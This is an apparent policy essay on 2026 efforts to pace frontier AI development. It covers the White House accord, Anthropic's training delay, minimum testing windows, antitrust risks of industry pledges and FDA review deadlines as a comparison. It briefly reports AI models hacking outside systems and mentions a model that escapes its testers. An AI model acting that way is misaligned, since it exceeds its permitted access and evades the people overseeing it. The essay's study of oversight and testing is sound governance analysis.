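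OpenAI responded within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he also said the shift towards safety would involve some sacrifice but would be worth it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also responded favourably, though approval is much weaker than a commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed review by a standards body, which would make developers less dependent on each other's promises.

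Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader has something to gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, but that applies less to a common testing period, because each developer would wait equally long after finishing a model and they would still finish in the same order.

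### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

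Each company committed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The company also has to make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
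3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord sets no testing period, no deadline for putting the four layers in place and no penalty for failing to do so. A company could keep all four commitments and test a model for only three days. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord has an outside auditor check whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so the auditor would have little basis for objecting to a three-day test if that was what the company intended.

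The accord also contains no promise by the signatories not to undercut one another. Its most useful provision for testing time may be the agreement to meet regularly and set updated safety standards and best practices, since those meetings could produce a common minimum. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the job as done, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI evidently had people whose job resembled the accord's second layer, but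 they lacked the power to make anyone wait. *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down without waiting for the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier.

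Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. If the company does not meet its standards by January, it will wait longer. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 第一财经, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

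| Measure | What has to wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of work on the next model's main training | At least six weeks |
| Internal waiting period | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve |

The pretraining delay gets the most attention, but it does not directly add testing time because it comes before the model exists. Anthropic could start training the model in January and still give METR only a week to test it in the spring. The delay may help indirectly if better preparation leaves testers with fewer faults to find.

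The 14-day wait is closer to a testing window. It gives testers ten business days before a new model starts to help build its successor, so it addresses the risk from internal use that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks rules tied to release dates miss. Ten business days is half the time that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations before release. The wait, which Anthropic calls an experiment, applies whether or not the tests find anything.

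The release pause lasts until Anthropic decides its filters are good enough, rather than for a fixed period. Ideally, a careful developer would work this way, but a company under commercial pressure may find it easier to lower its standard than to break a promise to wait a set number of days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The worldwide effect is likely smaller in part because rivals would keep working, and because Anthropic would continue its smaller-scale research and could use some of what it learns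 during the delay in its next model.

The delay sets Anthropic back roughly six weeks in the race and gives everyone else two to three more days. A company that accepts such a large setback for so little added time has a strong reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule.

### What rivals matched

OpenAI replied the same day, offering proposals rather than a delay. Altman and Brockman suggested limiting how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising that limit as confidence in safety measures grew. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model crossed a new threshold of ability. They argued that common standards were needed to avoid putting more careful companies at a disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. Altman and Brockman did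 not explain who would enforce these proposals.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, which hurt its competitive position. Unlike Anthropic's delay, the pause followed a series of security incidents. OpenAI revealed the pause only afterwards, so a rival that did not know about it could not have slowed down in response.

By early December no rival had publicly matched the six-week delay, the 14-day wait or the release pause. OpenAI did echo the calls for guardrails, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but that falls well short of matching any of these measures.

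Amodei thinks one company can improve the others' practices without an agreement, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, while the standard it sets at the "top" is still far too low.

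Events in 2026 fit a modest version of Amodei's theory. OpenAI matched embedded evaluators the same day, because they take some staff time and may embarrass a developer but need not delay a product. Steps that would let a rival get ahead have not spread. A minimum testing period is one of those steps, so developers probably won't adopt it just because another developer has.

In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals for pacing AI that the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

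### Agreeing on what counts as testing

A pledge about testing would be narrower than any of those proposals and easier to write, but it would still need a common definition of testing time. Suppose two developers each promise 20 business days of testing. The first starts counting with an early checkpoint, 15 business days before training ends, and releases the finished model five business days after training. The second starts counting when the model is finished. Both keep their promise, but the first can release its model three weeks sooner after training.

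The definition would therefore have to specify which version of a model starts the testing period. Use inside the company needs its own rule, and Anthropic's waiting period reflects this. Without such a rule, a developer could withhold a model from customers for four weeks while using it to help build the next one.

Developers would also have to agree on which models need the full period. OpenAI has suggested basing its capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what a model gains from reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published figures also came from its internal code, so outsiders could not reproduce them.

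Perplexity is a poor basis for a pledge between rival developers. Agreed tests run by an outside evaluator would be cruder but much harder to dispute. The signatories could use their meetings under the White House accord to replace tests that had become too easy for models.

### Seeing a breach in time

Amodei describes embedded evaluators as key to verifying any commitment about pace and compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They suit a testing pledge well because an evaluator with an employee's access can see when training ended, when outside testers got the model and when the company plans to launch it.

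Developers need to learn of a breach quickly more than they need to learn about it in depth. In the two-developer example, if gains and risks change at a constant rate, a developer that cuts its testing to one week comes out ahead only if its rival takes more than about ten days to release its own model. A rival with a finished model could release it within that time even if it learned of the breach on launch day, but a rival whose model was a month from ready would need advance warning. Quarterly reports like those Charnock and colleagues propose would usually come too late.

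An agreement would thus have to let evaluators promptly tell the other signatories a few facts, such as which version is being tested and how many days of testing are complete. They would not need to reveal anything about that version's abilities, which matters because developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race often take less care when they know each other's capabilities. Sharing launch dates between competitors carries legal risk, however, so evaluators might have to limit themselves to confirming that a company had completed its 20 days. Evaluators would also have to work at every signatory, and so far only Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to host them on these terms.

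### Responding to a breach

If a signatory cuts its testing short, the others can do the same. This deters cheating but harms the public, which then gets several hastily tested models instead of one. It would do less damage if the others shortened their testing for only one release, by no more than the violator did, and then returned to the full period. OpenAI's 2025 clause has some of the right conditions, because it requires the company to confirm the facts first and announce the change, but it sets no date for restoring the old safeguards.

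A limited response is also safer because some accusations will be wrong. For example, OpenAI's and METR's differing figures for the o3 test may reflect only different ways of counting days. Suppose the signatories release 36 models a year, about the recent pace of Anthropic and OpenAI together, and each release has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the agreement ended with the first accusation, false alarms alone would give it a 52% chance of ending within a year (1 − 0.98^36 ≈ 0.52).

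Penalties other than matching would be better for the public. Each developer could put its promise into its safety framework, which would make the promise binding under California's SB 53. The fines are small, but a confirmed breach of the law would probably worry customers and investors more than a broken promise. The promise would also need a notice period, perhaps 90 days, so that a developer could not drop it just before a release.

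Developers also don't want to be the first to commit, so each could publish a promise that takes effect only when a named group of rivals has published the same text. Until then, the promise wouldn't restrict the developer. Google DeepMind's framework already makes its measures depend on what other developers adopt, but it doesn't specify which developers or which measures. If it did, rivals would know exactly what they had to do to bring the promise into force.

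### Chinese and open-weight developers

The White House accord covers no Chinese company, so a pledge among its signatories would leave the leading Chinese developers free to release sooner. How much that matters depends on what the pledge requires. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A fixed window of 20 business days is four weeks, or 8% to 15% of a lead of that length. If developers can keep working on the next model during the window, they lose those weeks once, not with every release. American companies could then probably adopt such a pledge without Chinese participation and keep most of their lead.

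They could not absorb a slowdown of several years in the same way. Lifland argues that making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require international coordination. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would rather slow China down with export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. The two disagree about how long alignment will take, but a four-week testing window doesn't depend on which of them is right.

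In September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. The hotline could be used to report a model that escaped its testers, but it would not show whether the testers had enough time. The missile treaties that Anthropic took as an example allowed each side to inspect the other's sites, but China is unlikely to admit foreign evaluators into its AI companies soon.

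Developers that publish their models' weights are harder to include, wherever they are based. They often earn little from the model, so the threat that others will shorten their own testing in response may not deter them. But testing before release is more valuable for them than for other developers, because they cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

An agreement could survive outsiders like these if it let signatories shorten a test only in response to a model as capable as their own. A careless release at the frontier would let them shorten one test, but a release six months behind it would not. It would make sense to start with the American companies that publish weights and also signed the accord, such as Nvidia, because they already attend the meetings. The other signatories could ask them to complete the full testing period before putting any weights online.

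## Whether antitrust law allows such pledges

Competing AI developers that agree to test their models for longer may be breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people with paid AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Antitrust law leaves developers largely free to share test methods but probably forbids them to agree to delay releases. A shared minimum testing period of 20 business days falls between these two cases, and no court has ruled on one.

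### The subscribers' lawsuit

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California who want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they make a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and an injunction to end the alleged agreement.

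Plaintiffs in price-fixing cases usually have to piece together a secret deal. These plaintiffs argue that the companies made theirs in public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the plaintiffs take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | The coordination was taking shape |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes industry-wide coordination | An offer |
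| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse the proposal | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an antitrust exemption | Intent |
| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have worked together for several weeks | An agreement already in operation |

They also allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. But the plaintiffs do cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This inference is harsh, because it would count against any company that asked for permission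 first.

The alleged harm is unusual too, because subscription prices have not gone up. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements, so when improvements slow down, they get less for the same fee. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If the slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less than it would have been under full competition, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million over a year. After tripling, that would be $360 million, and a court could make any one of the four companies pay all of it.

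According to Levine, the plaintiffs concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product. This is a serious problem for their damages claim, because they have to prove a loss. It matters less for the injunction, because the Clayton Act lets private parties sue over threatened losses as well.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the case as good for safety, arguing that AI could "quickly spin out of human control" if private deals between for-profit companies govern it.

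As of 3 October, the four companies had not answered the complaint, and the court had not certified a class. Their answers were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to test for six months does not violate it. Anthropic's measures of 30 November are therefore fairly safe, as long as it did not arrange them with its rivals.

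Companies can form an agreement under antitrust law without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose a minimum ticket price on other cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each knew what the others were being asked to do. Most of them went along, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer a conspiracy. Similar behavior alone is not enough, because rivals often copy each other without an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court therefore required plaintiffs to plead facts that make an agreement plausible.

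The subscribers' case resembles *Interstate Circuit*, with Amodei's essay in place of the letter. But the film distributors changed their terms after receiving the letter, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI released at least six more models between the essay and the end of November. It is also unclear what the other executives accepted. Altman agreed with pacing in general but committed OpenAI only to the first step, embedded evaluators, which doesn't limit what anyone sells. The second step was to coordinate on standards and speed, and Amodei had written that some of that would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption was also milder than it sounds, because in the version Huamani quotes, OpenAI didn't need one to "begin the work of providing this confidence", which could easily mean safety checks.

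Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it concerns something the companies had done. They were probably within the law if they spent those weeks comparing test methods, but may not have been if they discussed how fast to release models. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since neither Lehane's remark nor the plaintiffs' account of the July statement includes it, and Musk's main contribution was to post that "Dario is right".

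Even a weak case can be expensive to defend. In 2010 a federal judge in Atlanta let passengers pursue a claim that Delta and AirTran had used public remarks, including some to investors, to agree on charging for a first checked bag. The airlines did not win the case until 2017.

These rules also affect how developers could write a testing pledge. Suppose each developer publishes a promise to test for 20 business days, and the promise takes effect once three named rivals have published the same text. A court would probably see an offer and three acceptances, even though nobody signed anything. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) points out a similar difficulty with OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could stop competing with a rival on its own initiative, but it would need the rival's consent to "start assisting" it.

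### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

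A few kinds of agreement, most famously price-fixing, are illegal "per se", or automatically. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed and caused a loss, and the court will not consider justifications for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too, and that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

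He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court explained that such limits are very likely to harm competition. In that case, though, the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams cannot have a league without agreeing on some things. AI developers would struggle to use that argument, since they can sell models without each other's help. They could argue instead that courts should not automatically condemn a new kind of agreement before having experience with it.

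If they won that point, they would still face *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers, who can compare safety along with other features when they choose between offers. An industry that thinks competition makes its products dangerous has to persuade Congress, because a court will not weigh that argument.

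This is a problem for any testing pledge, because the usual argument for one is that competition makes developers test too little. A lawyer who made that argument to a judge would be repeating the engineers' defence.

Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who were never customers. A court might accept that argument, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, so the difference is partly one of scale.

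Developers would have a stronger argument if they said that a pledge gives buyers better information. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court was slower to condemn a professional association's limits on advertising, because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims and the limits might have helped them compare dentists. Buyers of AI also cannot easily judge how well a developer tested its model. A common testing standard could let them compare models and trust them more, which would help competition.

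### Three agreements about testing

Sharing test methods carries the least antitrust risk. If Anthropic gives OpenAI a better test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, neither company has agreed to delay a release or raise prices. Courts would apply the rule of reason, and the benefits are easy to show. In 2025 the two companies evaluated each other's models, but only ones already on the market. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Results from an unreleased model show a rival what the developer plans to release and roughly when. Developers can reduce that risk by exchanging only the tests and leaving the results with an outside evaluator.

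A common 20-day minimum is much harder to judge. It covers how developers check a product, and each would still choose its own prices, features and launch date. A developer that starts testing early enough might not have to delay anything. But the pledge would rule out a kind of competition, since no signatory could win customers by releasing after a week of tests. In 1992 a federal appeals court largely upheld a finding that Detroit car dealers had broken the law by jointly limiting their showroom hours, although they had not agreed on prices or how many cars to sell.

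A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a 20-day minimum, but subscribers would argue that it is an output limit. The developers could defend it with the argument about information. Subscribers could reply that the developers could publish their testing times instead, which would inform buyers without binding anyone. That reply is legally strong, but in the two-developer example, disclosure changed behaviour only when buyers withheld more than $30 million from the hasty developer, so this less restrictive option might protect very little testing.

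The potential damages are also much larger than the fines for testing too little. Suppose the minimum testing time delays a new model by three weeks, and the model would have been worth $2 a month more to each of 10 million subscribers. They lose about $14 million, which becomes $42 million because antitrust damages are tripled. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for breaking a published safety promise at $1 million per violation.

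Developers could reduce the antitrust risk of a minimum testing period by each contracting with an evaluator instead of agreeing with each other. Felstead discusses a version of this for pauses, in which each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. He considers it more defensible than a direct agreement, but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. Testing contracts could avoid that problem if METR's contract with each developer guaranteed 20 business days of testing regardless of what the others did.

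Such contracts would lose much of a pledge's effectiveness, since a developer signs a pledge because its rivals do. Felstead makes the same point about pauses, that the commitment, notice, verification and penalties that make an agreement effective can also be used in court to prove it exists. If an evaluator tells the other signatories on day 8 that a company is about to release its model, they can respond in time, but they also learn a competitor's launch plans. Responding to a breach by cutting one's own testing is less legally risky than it looks, because the developer has only gone back to competing, which is legal.

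A joint delay of releases is the most legally risky of the three for the companies. If four developers agree to hold back their next models until January, they have directly limited output, and a good motive would probably not be a defense. In a similar case in 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to install pollution controls only on dates they had set together. The companies settled without admitting it. The carmakers were accused of holding back a public benefit, whereas AI developers would be trying to prevent harm, but a court that applied the per se rule would not consider the difference.

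### The legal routes

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, because existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection. He is right about cooperation on testing methods, but these routes offer much less protection for an agreement to delay release.

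| Route | Shared test methods | Common 20-day minimum | Joint delay of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Well protected | Partly protected | Little or no protection |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason and lower damages | Doubtful | Excluded |
| Justice Department review letter | Reassurance from the department only | Reassurance from the department only | Hard to obtain |
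| Defense Production Act agreement | Antitrust defence, if approved | Antitrust defence, if approved | Antitrust defence, if approved |
| Petitioning the government | Protects only the request | Protects only the request | Protects only the request |
| Statutory exemption | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

Companies often set technical standards together, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them, but the process has to be fair. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. A 20-day standard would therefore be safest if an open body that included evaluators, customers and small developers wrote it, and each company then decided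 alone whether to adopt it. AEF-1 partly fits that description, since evaluators and academics wrote much of it. But if the largest developers promised each other to adopt it, that would again be an agreement between rivals. A 2004 law reduces the damages that standards bodies can face, but it does not cover the companies that take part in them.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act encourages joint research. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time are liable for actual damages instead of triple. In the earlier example of an overcharge, that would reduce damages from $360 million to $120 million. Felstead believes that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, because the act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so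 a joint laboratory for testing models would probably qualify, while an agreement to delay releasing them would not. A careful lawyer probably wouldn't rely on the act to protect a 20-day minimum, because it is too close to the exclusion.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. A letter would be useful for a 20-day minimum, because the companies could submit the exact text before anyone signed it. The protection is narrow, though, because the department can change its mind. The letter also does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a favourable one would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

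The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report test results, also has a section on voluntary agreements between companies. The government must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials sponsor the talks, and the Attorney General must then find in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the purpose. Companies that carry out an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. This is the only existing route that could cover all three kinds of testing agreement without a new law, but it is available only if the administration wants such an agreement.

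Rivals may also lobby together, even for a rule that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this principle, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, in two cases in the 1960s. It protects the part of the July statement that asked the government for help, and it would protect four developers who jointly asked Congress for a 20-day minimum. It would not protect a private agreement among them to start the 20 days while Congress considers the request.

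The White House accord gives the companies limited protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by pointing out that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Trump's signature is more than tacit approval, but a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing an accord. Meetings to compare safety practices should be lawful, but if the signatories used them to agree on release dates, they could not rely on the accord as a defence.

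An exemption passed by Congress could give companies the most protection. Felstead points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar law for AI could cover information about incidents, test results and dangerous abilities. It would also have to override state antitrust laws, or companies could face the same claims under them.

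### European competition law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also forbids agreements that restrict competition, and it names limits on "technical development" as an example. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, more than three times the AI Act's 3% limit for developers of general-purpose models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

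A pledge to test longer would be easier to defend than the carmakers' agreement, because it would raise a standard instead of capping one. A pledge to improve models more slowly is closer to what the carmakers did. European law is also more open than American law to justifications for such agreements, because Article 101 exempts those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and they bear the risk if they are wrong.

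The Code of Practice avoids most of this problem for testing time. Each signatory makes its commitments under a scheme that the AI Act provides for, and independent experts set the figure of 20 business days. Developers can therefore follow the same figure without negotiating it among themselves.

### The dispute over a waiver

According to Huamani, Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government need not take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Developers probably don't need a waiver to discuss test methods, but they clearly would need one to discuss limiting the pace of progress, which is Amodei's second step. His November essay puts more emphasis on legislation, which would avoid the antitrust problem if the law itself set the limits.

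The request may have grown since September. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration was accusing them of trying to keep competitors out. The accusation has some force against a joint slowdown, because leading companies that agree to slow down together face less pressure from each other. It is weaker against a minimum testing period, which a new company can meet by waiting four weeks, though a costly standard for what must happen during those weeks could still favour large companies.

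Congress does not look more willing to grant an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. Hawley has proposed mandatory federal evaluation of advanced AI, so he objects to private coordination, not to testing.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The charge is too strong for Amodei, who said openly which kind of talks needed a waiver and has since slowed his company without one. But antitrust law has never stopped any developer from giving METR 20 business days for testing, and critics are right to ask why companies need an exemption before they do things the law already allows.

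Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. As a compromise, he would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk. Companies could adopt them only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability, and under a process that is open, temporary and subject to review. Such a trigger suits a pause better than a standing minimum of 20 days, which would apply even when testers had found nothing. Felstead also wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new ones.

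Antitrust specialists mostly want guidance as well. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and published no count of the answers, so the survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion. But the Chamber had little reason to understate support for an exemption that large companies wanted.

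Guidance would help most with the 20-day minimum, where the law is unclear and the agreement is modest. It would not stop private lawsuits, but a judge might give some weight to the agencies' view that the rule of reason applies. Guidance could do little to protect a joint delay, because it cannot override the Supreme Court's decisions on output limits. Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Warner's 45-day bill would impose such a duty by requiring all developers to give the government time with their models, so they would not need an agreement with each other.

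## Review deadlines at the US drug regulator

Warner's bill would make government testers work to a fixed period. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed drugs this way since 1992, promising drug companies decisions by a target date. Most studies of the policy have found that drugs approved just before those dates turned out less safe than others, though the FDA's own staff disagree.

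### The 30-day clock and the approval clock

The FDA's shorter deadline applies when a company asks to test a new drug on people. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless reviewers impose a "clinical hold". The FDA has acknowledged that this gives reviewers "little time to decide". But they can impose a hold if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks, so they don't have to prove that the drug is dangerous.

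The approval clock starts years later, when the company has finished its trials and applies to sell the drug. Until 1992 these reviews had no deadline. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the FDA charge companies fees, which it uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates. The target for deciding on ordinary new drugs was originally 12 months and was shortened to 10 months in 1997. "Priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, have a six-month target. The current targets are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*.

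| | 30-day clock | Approval clock for new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | When the FDA receives the application | 60 days after the FDA receives the application |
| Length | 30 days | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, in 90% of cases |
| If reviewers have not finished | The trial may begin | The company still cannot sell the drug |
| How reviewers get more time | Clinical hold | One three-month extension, for example after major new data |

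The FDA can also meet a review target by turning the drug down, since its goal is to "review and act". No law requires it to meet the targets, but missing too many could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). A drug that has missed its date can no longer count towards the 90%, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

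### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The near-deadline drugs also had 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet.

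Three FDA officials, led by the economist Clark Nardinelli, replied in the same journal that the study contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the link. Carpenter conceded some mistakes and published his raw data with a 151-page memo. "I'll frankly admit that we omitted four or five of the black box warnings," he wrote, but he said the FDA had missed many too.

His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines, 15% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new black-box warning, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction narrowed the gap from 11 percentage points to 10.

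But those percentages come to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 were wrongly included, a simple statistical test could no longer rule out chance. This is why the two sides argued so hard over individual warning labels, and why the 2008 study alone cannot settle the question.

### Later studies

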